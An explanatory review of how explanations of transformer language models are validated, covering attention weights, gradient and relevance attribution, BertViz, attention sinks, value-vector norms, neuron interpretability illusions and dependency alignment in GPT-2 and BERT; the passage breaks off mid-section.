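# How explanations of transformer language models are validated: alignment, correlation and weight visualisation

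## What is being validated, and against what?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns probabilities for the next word, for a missing word, or for a label such as "positive review". It computes them through millions or billions of multiplications, too many for anyone to see directly why it produced a given output. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which summarise the computation in a form people can understand, most often a score for each word of the input or a picture of which words the network linked to which. Validating an explanation means checking whether it describes what the network did. Much of the founding work dates from 2018 to 2020 and used models that are tiny by present standards. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Copenhagen, still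 describes the accuracy of explanations about the model as an open validation problem.

### From tokens to one row of attention

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) puts the number of layers at 12 to 96 or more. Each layer passes information between the vectors, because the meaning and grammar of a word depend on other words. In the textbook's example "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb must be plural to agree with "keys", even though the singular "cabinet" comes right before it.

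Attention heads do the exchanging. Each layer has several of them side by side; the first transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, built for translation, had eight. A head multiplies every token's vector by three matrices of learned numbers and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it compares the query of $i$ with the key of each token $j$ by a dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up), then converts the scores into shares:

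$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The share $\alpha_{ij}$, called the attention weight, lies between 0 and 1, and the weights in each row add up to 1. $d_k$ is the number of entries in each query and key vector, 64 in the original model. Vaswani and colleagues divided by its square root because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and they suspected that very large scores would nearly stall training.

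Suppose an attention head updates "are" in "The keys to the cabinet are", and its query and key vectors have two entries each, with invented values. The first entry of a key vector marks nouns and the second marks plurals. The query vector for "are" is (2, 1), so plural nouns score highest.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
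| The | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.057 | (0, 0) |
| keys | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.12 | 8.34 | 0.477 | (2, 1) |
| to | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.057 | (0, 0) |
| the | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.057 | (0, 0) |
| cabinet | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.41 | 4.11 | 0.235 | (−2, 1) |
| are | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.116 | (0, 0) |

Each weight is one exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, 17.48. The weighted sum of the values is 0.477 × (2, 1) + 0.235 × (−2, 1) = (0.48, 0.71), since the other values are all zero. If the first entry of a value stands for grammatical number, positive for plural and negative for singular, the verb receives a weakly plural signal. A token's contribution depends on its value as well as its weight, so "are", which has a weight of 0.116 on itself, contributes nothing because its value vector is zero.

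The model then joins the outputs of all the heads in the layer, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the token's existing vector. A small feedforward network transforms each vector separately, and the next layer repeats the process. After a few layers, the vector at the position of "cabinet" also contains information from "The", "keys" and "to", so attention to that position is no longer attention to the word "cabinet" alone.

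The type of model determines which tokens a head can draw on. Encoder models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, process the whole text in both directions. Developers train them to fill in masked words, then usually adapt them to a task such as classification. Decoder models, which include the GPT family and the systems behind today's chatbots, predict the next token and give every later token an attention weight of zero. The row for "are" would therefore also cover "on the table" in BERT but not in GPT. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) organise their survey, *Towards Transparent AI*, around this difference because a method that suits one type may not suit the other.

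The type of model also affects how to interpret the evidence, since much of the early work used BERT. Unlike in BERT, a verb in a decoder can't attend to an object that follows it, so the link between them can appear only in the object's row of the attention matrix. A classifier also produces a single label to explain, while a chatbot's answer consists of hundreds of predictions, one per token. Sun notes that researchers have only recently adapted the usual scoring methods to decoder models and multi-token outputs.

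### The explanations under test

Attention weights can be used as an explanation without any extra computation. A researcher takes the weights of one head, or an average over heads and layers, and reads a high weight as a sign that the token mattered. This looked promising from the start, and Vaswani and colleagues remarked that many heads in their model seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of sentences. Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether the weights should count as explanations, and the zero value in the table above is one reason for doubt.

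Gradient-based attribution measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. In its simplest form it multiplies this rate of change, the gradient, by the input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how that can fail with a function of one variable, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The function climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so $x$ gets no credit, although nothing else could have raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

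$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope of the example function is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is therefore 0.5, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full rise. Here $\alpha$ is a position on the line, not an attention weight. The scores always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For text, the baseline can be a vector of zeros in place of each word, and researchers usually sum the scores over a token's vector to get one number per token.

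Leave-one-out needs no calculus. The researcher deletes one token, runs the model again and records how far the probability of the original prediction $\hat{y}$ falls:

$$s_i = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \text{ without token } i)$$

If a sentiment classifier gives "The acting is superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive and "The acting is" a probability of 0.55, then "superb" scores 0.40, the difference between them. Variants mask or replace the token instead of deleting it. Scoring tokens one at a time can understate the importance of redundant words. In "superb, wonderful acting", either adjective may be enough for the prediction, so both can score near zero.

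Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network until it reaches the input. Fantozzi and Naldi (2024), in *The Explainability of Transformers*, give the rule for the relevance $R$ of neuron $i$ as

$$R_i^{(l-1)} = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}} R_j^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is a neuron's activation and $w$ the strength of a connection. A neuron with relevance 1 that received 0.6 from one input and 0.2 from another thus passes back 0.75 and 0.25, in proportion. Bach and colleagues proposed the method in 2015, and it suited image networks. Transformers complicate it: they use other activation functions, they add each layer's input to its output, and they multiply computed vectors with one another in the attention step. Each of these needs a rule of its own, so two researchers who both report LRP on a transformer may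 not have computed the same thing.

Probes do not score the input at all. A researcher freezes the model, runs sentences through it, stores the vectors from some layer and trains a small classifier to predict a property such as part of speech from them. High accuracy means that the information is present in those vectors. It leaves open whether the model does anything with it, as Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, point out. (They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds a rival kind of model, but the point is an old one and few would contest it.)

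All the scoring methods rest on choices that the heat map does not show, such as what replaces a missing word, which baseline counts as neutral, or what quantity the backward pass conserves. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many of the disagreements between methods to such choices. The disagreements are large. Krishna and colleagues, whom they cite, compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Either some of those rankings were wrong about which inputs mattered, or the methods defined importance differently. Sarpong and Commey lean towards the second view, and think the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed.

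### Faithful or merely plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) urges researchers to distinguish two senses in which an explanation can be good. An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model used to reach its output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces people.

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) uses two extreme cases to distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. A printout of all the model's internal weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation, but no reader could understand it. If researchers instead asked readers which words they themselves would rely on, then presented those answers back to them as the model's explanation, the readers would find it entirely plausible even though it had no connection with the model.

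Ordinary cases are harder to judge. Suppose a heat map for a film review marks "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome". The heat map may be wrong, or the model may have picked up a quirk of its training data that made "the" and "a" informative, in which case the heat map is accurate and has exposed a fault in the model. The reader cannot tell which by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about the reverse error, a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model arrived at its prediction. They imagine a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

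An explanation can also be useful without reflecting how the model made its prediction. In another of Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiments, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations, catch more of the model's errors and do better at their task, even though the highlighted tokens had nothing to do with any prediction.

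### Why there is no answer key

Developers can inspect every number in their own model, but they have no statement of its reasons, in words or scores, to compare an explanation against. People cannot supply one. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge its explanations, they would not need the explanations. Human annotations of the "right" words do not help with judging faithfulness either, because they record how the task should be done, while an explanation also has to cover the model's mistakes.

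Experiments on the model have a different problem. If deleting the highest-scoring words changes the prediction, the reason may be that those words mattered, or that the mangled text is unlike anything the model was trained on. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would distinguish between artefacts of the altered data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method. They turned instead to axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have.

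Axioms can leave the choice of attribution method open even when the function is fully known. For example, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 when the input moves from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller input along the straight line between those points. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time and averages over the possible orders, which gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer seems somewhat subjective. Part of the difficulty is therefore in defining "contribution", and it would remain even if the model were completely transparent.

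Researchers therefore work with proxies, each of which rests on an assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three such assumptions behind existing tests, without endorsing them. The first is that two models that always make the same predictions also reason in the same way, so a faithful method must explain both alike. The second is that a model reasons similarly whenever it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. The third, which underlies tests that delete highlighted words, is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that the parts contribute independently. The redundant adjectives above are a counterexample to independence. Lyu and colleagues reject the first assumption because different sorting algorithms produce the same sorted list through very different steps. So a failed test may count against the assumption as much as against the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg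 don't expect any method to be faithful in every case, and they call for measuring the degree of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

### Four ways of testing

In *On the Explainability of Natural Language Processing Deep Models*, El Zini and Awad (2022) examined how researchers had evaluated explanations of transformers in practice. They found that researchers tested some specific syntactic or semantic aspect through alignment, correlation, general explainability methods such as layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), or weight visualisation.

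Alignment in this literature means agreement with a linguistic structure, such as the grammatical links in a sentence, not with human values. Vig and Belinkov, for instance, measured how much of the attention in GPT-2 runs between grammatically related words. A correlation test compares an explanation with another measure of importance, as Jain and Wallace did when they compared attention weights with gradient scores. Ding and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to translation models to learn more than they could from the attention weights. Visualisation means plotting the weights for chosen sentences and looking for a pattern, as Rocktäschel and colleagues did with pairs of sentences in which one might follow from the other.

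The classification is loose. LRP is itself an explanation method that needs validation, so a check against it depends on LRP being sound. The examples are also less about transformers than the heading suggests. Rocktäschel and colleagues published in 2015, two years before the first transformer, and Fantozzi and Naldi record that the translation models of Ding and colleagues were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word. The listed studies judged explanations against grammar, against another explanation method, or by visual inspection of a plot. None of these is the model's own reasoning, and a good match with grammar, taken alone, is better evidence that an explanation is plausible than that it is faithful. The survey covers tests that omit words elsewhere, under explanations of single decisions. Tests varied so much from paper to paper that El Zini and Awad called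 for a common framework.

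## What can a picture of the weights show?

Heat maps of attention are older than the transformer. *Reasoning about Entailment with Neural Attention* (Rocktäschel, Grefenstette and colleagues, 2015) included them for a system that classified whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The system used two LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with a running memory. The first produced a vector at each word of the premise. As the second processed the hypothesis, an attention step computed a new set of weights at each word and used them to take a weighted sum of the premise vectors. The paper plots these weights as a grid, with one sentence along each side and darker cells for larger weights.

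The grids look like evidence of reasoning. "Airplane" lines up with "aircraft", "trashcan" with "garbage can", and "kids" with both "boy" and "girl". From the word-by-word grids, Rocktäschel and colleagues concluded that the system could resolve synonyms, use some common-sense knowledge and ignore irrelevant clauses. A simpler version of the system computed its weights only once, after reading both sentences. Given a premise with a yellow toy and a pink coat, and a hypothesis that got the coat's colour wrong, it put its weight on "pink" and not on "yellow", which they took as a sign of contextual understanding.

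They also warned against reading too much into the weights, and the reason is visible in their formula for the vector that goes to the classifier:

$$h^* = \tanh(W^p r + W^x h_N)$$

Here $r$ is the attention-weighted sum and $h_N$ is the second network's last vector, which reaches the classifier whatever the weights are. The second network also starts from the first one's final memory, so $h_N$ can carry information about the premise without attention. When the two sentences were unrelated, the attention weight shifted to function words, and Rocktäschel and colleagues thought that $h_N$ probably determined the answer. The heat map looks as definite when the answer depends on $h_N$ as when it depends on $r$.

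Attention raised accuracy from 80.9% to 82.3% with one set of weights and to 83.5% with word-by-word weights. These figures are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show that matching "airplane" to "aircraft" caused the improvement. The researchers also picked the published examples by hand from ten randomly drawn sentence pairs for each model. El Zini and Awad point out that highlighting a word doesn't show whether its part of speech, its meaning or its accumulated context mattered. The vector at "pink", for example, already contained information from the words before it.

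### Three views in BertViz

A transformer produces many more such grids. The larger version of BERT has 24 layers with 16 heads each, so it produces 384 for a single input. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented BertViz, an open-source tool that displays these grids in three ways.

The head view shows the same text in two columns and draws lines from each token on the left to the tokens on the right that it takes information from. Thicker lines mean larger weights, and colours identify heads. The model view shows every head as a thumbnail in a table, with one row per layer, so that a user can spot a pattern and click to enlarge it. The neuron view shows how the weights for one chosen token are computed. It displays the token's query vector, the key vector of every other token, the entry-by-entry products of the query and each key, the dot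 products and the resulting weights.

Vig used the head view to look for gender bias in GPT-2. He gave the model the sentence "The doctor asked the nurse a question" followed by either "She" or "He". In one head, "She" put a strong weight on "nurse", while "He" put more on "doctor". The model's continuations also treated the nurse as the woman and the doctor as the man. This match makes it reasonable to suspect that the head contributes to the bias, but Vig did not switch the head off to see whether the output changed.

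The neuron view can suggest a more specific hypothesis. In another GPT-2 head, the weights fell steadily with distance. The query vectors were nearly identical for all tokens except the first, so the content of the text made little difference, and a few vector entries seemed to produce the decline. If so, changing those entries should change the rate of decline. Vig proposed this experiment but did not report running it.

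Many other tools followed. Braşoveanu and Andonie (2020), in *Visualizing Transformers for NLP*, examined around 50 papers with transformer visualisations and complained that some popular charts needed extra documentation, because they thought a visualisation should explain itself. *AttentionViz* (2023) plots the queries and keys of all 144 heads of a model as clouds of points, so users can compare heads over many sentences instead of one. Clearer or broader visualisations still show the weights, though. BertViz left out the value vectors, which Vig listed as a future addition.

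### Null attention and attention sinks

In the model view of GPT-2, some thumbnails show a triangle because the lines from nearly every token lead back to the first one. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured how common this is in GPT-2 small, using sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 57% of attention went to the first token, and in some heads the figure was over 97%. The first token is whatever word begins the sentence, and Vig and Belinkov concluded that attention goes there when nothing elsewhere in the sentence is relevant to the head. They called this null attention and removed it before comparing the remaining weights with grammar.

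BERT shows a similar pattern with a different target, the special separator token that marks where each passage in its input ends. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, ran 1,000 Wikipedia segments of up to 128 tokens through the model and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to separators. If attention were spread evenly, two separators in 128 tokens would together get about 1/64 of it.

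Clark and colleagues doubted that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use, because the separators themselves put over 90% of their attention on separators and so gathered almost nothing from the passage. In one head, objects attended to their verbs, while words that were not nouns mostly attended to the separator, as if the head's function did not apply to them. Clark and colleagues also computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention were very small, so slightly more or less of it would barely have changed the output. They suggested that the heaviest lines in the picture represent a "no-op", an operation that does nothing.

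A gradient only measures the effect of a tiny change, and a large change can still have a large effect. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao et al., 2023), which gave the phenomenon its current name, showed this. In inputs of 4,096 tokens, the last token often gave more than half of its attention to the first, in all but the two bottom layers. Removing the initial tokens badly damaged the model's performance. The weights in a row must add up to 1, so if the first token holds 0.6 and is removed, every other weight grows by a factor of 2.5. This can disturb the rest of the model's computation even if the removed token had no useful content.

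Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, tested separately how the first token's word and its position affect the attention it receives. In 300 texts of 40 tokens each (film reviews, maths problems and computer code), 56.3% of the later tokens' attention in layers 4 to 11 of GPT-2 small went to the first position. Blanking out the first token's word vector left the figure almost unchanged, at 56.1%, but replacing its position vector with that of the second position reduced it to 1.7%. A thick line to "The" at the start of a sentence therefore reflects the word's position and has almost nothing to do with the word itself.

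Attention sinks are more common in larger models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads that give the first token more than 80% of their attention on average. Such heads made up 46% of the total in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, 73% in the 70-billion version and 78% in the 405-billion version. A plot of the attention weights of a randomly chosen head in the largest model will therefore usually show a sink.

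Barbero and colleagues think that sinks help keep tokens' vectors distinct. Each layer blends information between tokens, and after many layers the vectors risk becoming too alike. A head blends less when it puts most of its attention on an uninformative token. They tested the idea on Google's Gemma 7B by swapping one word in a text, such as "greatest" for "best". The effect of the swap spread much further through the other tokens' vectors when they removed the beginning-of-text token that serves as the sink.

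Sinks can be avoided, however. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models with a gate that multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token. The gate gives a head another way to contribute nothing. Average attention to the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and in one layer from 83% to 4%. The gated models did slightly better on most benchmarks and more than 10 points better on a test of long texts. These results fit the no-op explanation well. They are hard to reconcile with the stronger claim by Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts, unless that claim covers only transformers without a gate. They also show that two models of nearly the same design and ability can produce very different attention pictures.

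Tests that remove whole heads support the same conclusion. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that removing any single head with a high sink score had minimal effects on performance in a broad multiple-choice exam. The tests used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. Other heads may have compensated for the missing one, so the result does not show that the models could do without all of these heads at once.

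Researchers still disagree about whether a sink is empty. *BOS Summary* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, cites recent analysis in which the sink holds structured information about the whole input and shapes the model's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives much attention but contributes little. By that definition, nobody can identify a sink from the weights alone, because they show how much attention a token receives but not how much it contributes.

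### Large weights on short vectors

The other half is the size of what the weights multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector of token $j$ as it enters the layer, and $f(x_j)$ is that vector after the head's value transformation and its share of the layer's output matrix. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the length of token $j$'s whole contribution, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$.

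Suppose a head in a sentiment classifier spreads its attention over two tokens, with invented numbers:

| Token | Attention weight | $f(x)$ | Length of $f(x)$ | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| separator | 0.90 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| superb | 0.10 | (3, 4) | 5.00 | 0.50 |

BertViz's head view would draw a heavy line to the separator and a faint one to "superb", even though "superb" contributes more than five times as much to the output as the separator does.

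Something close to this happens in BERT. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 Wikipedia sequences through its base version, the model that Clark and colleagues had studied. For separators, the weight and the length of the vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so larger weights tended to go with shorter vectors, and the two largely cancelled out. The correlation was weaker for full stops and commas, at −0.25, and close to zero for ordinary words. Plotting lengths instead of weights showed that separators contributed little.

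They found a second effect that a heat map of the weights does not show. BERT plays down common words such as "the", which carry little information, by giving them shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. Across BERT's vocabulary, a word's frequency rank correlated strongly with the length of its vector (0.75), and rarer words tended to have longer vectors. Frequency rank had almost no correlation with attention weight (0.06).

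The same holds for the sinks of newer models. Gu and colleagues report in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) that the first token has unusually short value vectors. Its key vectors are also short, but it still receives large weights because they point in nearly the same direction as the queries, and a dot product depends on the angle between two vectors as well as on their lengths. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B in which the weights and the value vectors have clearly different roles. The head puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the beginning-of-text token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-text token has the shortest.

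Multiplying by the length corrects an error and takes little compute. In a German-to-English translation model, Kobayashi and colleagues also recovered more accurate word-to-word correspondences from the resulting values than from the weights alone. But length leaves out direction, which matters in the earlier example, "The keys to the cabinet are". The contributions of "keys" and "cabinet" push the signal for singular or plural in opposite directions, yet a chart of their lengths, 1.07 and 0.53, would make both words look helpful. The calculation also covers only one layer at a time, so it doesn't account for how earlier layers have already mixed information from different words.

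### Which examples reach the reader

A paper can print only a few pictures, and researchers tend to choose ones with a visible pattern. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that a few examples can badly mislead even when they are selected by a fixed rule. The paper studied neurons, the single entries of BERT's output vectors, instead of attention weights, but in both cases researchers infer an explanation from examples. To interpret a neuron, they usually run many sentences through the model, collect those on which the neuron is most active, and look for what those sentences have in common.

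The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer followed a different pattern in each dataset. Those from the website Quora all asked about the meaning of a song, which on its own would have suggested a neuron for songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

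Bolukbasi and colleagues then measured how often such patterns occur. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random picks. They also judged top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all the neurons.

| What the ten sentences had in common | Sets in which both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Highest activity on one neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
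| Highest score on a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
| Nothing, drawn at random | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The low figure for random sentences rules out the simplest explanation, that people will see a pattern in anything. The patterns among the top examples were real but not specific to individual neurons, since an arbitrary mixture of neurons did equally well. BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of BERT's vector space, so the cluster changes with the collection. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

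Bolukbasi and colleagues advise checking an interpretation on several datasets, and this advice applies directly to attention. Vig's two sentences about a doctor and a nurse are a starting point, but the head would have to behave the same way with other professions, sentence structures and kinds of text before anyone could call it a gender head. Even then, a consistent pattern in the weights would not show whether the model's output depends on it.

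### What people do with highlights

A picture also needs a reader, and researchers can measure what the reader gets out of it. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol*, asked employees of a data science consultancy to label film texts, 100 per person. In one experiment they judged whether a review was positive or negative, and in two others they chose between two film genres. Each text had some words shaded in blue, and the source of the shading varied at random from text to text:

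- attention, averaged over the heads of the last layer, from the special token that the classifier uses for its decision
- LIME, which fits a simple model to altered copies of the text
- SHAP, which averages a word's effect over many combinations of words
- random numbers

The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller BERT with six layers. Bhan and colleagues reasoned that a good explanation should help people label faster and more accurately.

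| Experiment | Seconds per text, attention | Seconds per text, random | Accuracy, attention | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (positive or negative) | 10.52 | 11.21 | 96.1% | 95.2% |
| 2 (genre) | 9.13 | 8.79 | 80.9% | 79.9% |
| 3 (genre) | 10.85 | 12.28 | 85.9% | 83.0% |

People answered significantly faster with shading from attention than with random shading in experiments 1 and 3. In experiment 2 they were slightly slower on average, and no method had a significant effect. Attention did about as well as LIME and SHAP, with much less computation. The accuracy gaps are small, and the significance tests that Bhan and colleagues describe cover speed. They report 50, 25 and 25 participants for the three experiments in the description of the method, but twice as many in the results.

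So attention shading contains information that readers can use, unlike random shading. But the experiment measures whether the shaded words help a person reach the right label, so its result is evidence about plausibility, not faithfulness. Shading that marked the words people find telling would do very well even if the classifier had ignored all of them. Bhan and colleagues also used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so readers never saw an explanation of a wrong prediction.

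### Randomising the weights

If neither experts nor ordinary readers can tell a faithful picture from a convincing one, a cruder test may help. Adebayo and colleagues proposed one for image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrew the explanation each time. This removes what the network learned, so a map that explains its learned behaviour should change. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a popular method that traces the output back to the pixels and discards negative signals on the way, still produced crisp outlines of the object after the upper layers had become random. It was working much like an edge detector, and its maps had looked convincing because they traced the object's edges.

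Clark and colleagues made a similar comparison for attention. They trained a small classifier to work out a sentence's grammatical structure from BERT's attention weights, together with word vectors from a separate source. They then repeated this with a BERT whose weights were random, apart from its vectors for words and positions. With the trained model, the classifier picked the right grammatical parent for 77% of words, far more than with the random one. Attention maps therefore reflect what BERT learned in training, though the researchers extracted the structure with a separate classifier and didn't need to see it in a picture.

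Explanations based on sparse autoencoders are much newer and have fared worse. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a language model's internal vectors as combinations of a few items from a long list of "features". Researchers, or another language model, then name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active, as was done for the song neuron. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights. An automated scoring system rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained transformers, across several model sizes. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, but many regularities in the text it receives survive random processing.

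The result means that a high interpretability score cannot, on its own, show that a feature reflects something the model learned, though a feature labelled "legal language" may still represent exactly that. Failing the test is also more informative than passing it. An explanation that stays the same when the weights are randomised does not depend on the trained weights. If the explanation changes, it depends on them in some way but may still give the wrong account of how the model reached its answer.

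## Do attention heads follow grammar?

Researchers can count how often attention weights match a grammatical analysis of the same sentences, instead of judging the match by eye. The usual analysis is a dependency tree, which links every word except the root, normally the main verb, to one parent, the word it modifies or completes. Each link has a label, such as subject, object or determiner. In "Yesterday she fed the cats", the root is "fed". "Yesterday", "she" and "cats" depend on it, and "the" depends on "cats". Linguists often call the parent a "head", which is unrelated to an attention head.

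### Dependency alignment

Vig and Belinkov measured how much of each attention head's weight joins grammatically linked words. They used GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, and called the measure dependency alignment:

$$\text{DepAl} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)\, dep(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

Here $x$ runs through the sentences of a corpus, and $dep$ is 1 if the two tokens have a dependency link and 0 otherwise. The inner sum stops at $j = i$ because GPT-2 is a decoder. Both sums leave out null attention to the first token.

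Suppose an attention head gives the example sentence these weights, which are invented. Bold marks the pairs with a grammatical link.

| From | to Yesterday (left out) | to she | to fed | to the | to cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 0.7 | 0.3 | | | |
| fed | 0.4 | **0.5** | 0.1 | | |
| the | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| cats | 0.3 | 0.0 | **0.4** | **0.2** | 0.1 |

Without the "Yesterday" column, the weights add up to 2.0. The bold ones add up to 1.1, so the alignment is 1.1 / 2.0 = 0.55. A head that spread its attention evenly over the same ten cells would get 3/10, or 0.30.

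Leaving out the first token can exclude real matches from the score. "Yesterday" depends on "fed", but the attention weight of 0.4 between them isn't counted. And if a head gives nearly all its attention to the first token, its score is calculated from the small remainder.

### A high score from word order alone

Vig and Belinkov ran the test on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The highest alignment of any head was 0.42, in layer 4, and that head attends to the previous token whatever the text. In this corpus, a token had a 42% chance of a grammatical link with its neighbour, so always picking the previous token would give the same score without any knowledge of grammar.

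The same rule does even better on the example sentence. From "fed" it correctly picks "she", and from "cats" it correctly picks "the", but from "the" it wrongly picks "fed". It therefore scores 2 out of 3, or 0.67, compared with 0.55 for the invented head, although the invented head also connected "cats" with its verb.

The problem extends beyond one head. The chance of a grammatical link falls from 0.42 for adjacent tokens to 0.07 at a distance of five and 0.02 at a distance of ten, so short-range attention tends to score well on alignment, whatever makes it short-range. Across GPT-2's heads, average attention distance and alignment had a correlation of −0.73. Layers 2 to 4 had both the highest alignment and the shortest attention, so it is hard to know how much of their score is due to grammar.

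To expose heads that go by position, Vig and Belinkov computed a second score, variability:

$$\text{Variability} = \frac{\sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} |\alpha_{ij}(x) - \bar{\alpha}_{ij}|}{2 \sum_x \sum_i \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}(x)}$$

The term $\bar{\alpha}_{ij}$ is the average weight from position $i$ to position $j$ over all sentences. As an example, variability can be calculated for two sentences using only the fifth token's weights. If all the weight goes to the fourth token in both sentences, the weights equal their averages and the variability is 0. If it all goes to the fourth token in one sentence and the second token in the other, each of these positions averages 0.5. The weights then differ from their averages by 0.5 four times, so the variability is 2 / (2 × 2) = 0.5. The maximum is 1, and the layer 4 head scored 0.004, the lowest in the model.

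High variability shows only that a head's attention depends on the content of the text, and that content may have nothing to do with grammar. For example, one head in layer 5 concentrates on words in repeated phrases. Low alignment, in turn, does not show that a head ignores grammar. One head in the last layer attends from the end of a long noun phrase back to its main noun. In a phrase that begins "the prospects of Anglo-American assistance" and ends "in another war with Germany", it attends from "Germany" to "prospects". This probably helps GPT-2 predict the verb that comes next. The behaviour is grammatical in the ordinary sense, but it does not count towards the alignment score because "Germany" has no direct link to "prospects".

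### One relation at a time

A total over all links can also hide a head that specialises in one of them. Clark and colleagues therefore tested each of the 144 heads in BERT's base version on each type of relation separately. They took the other word with the largest weight as the head's guess at a word's parent,

$$\hat{p}(i) = \arg\max_{j \ne i} \alpha_{ij}$$

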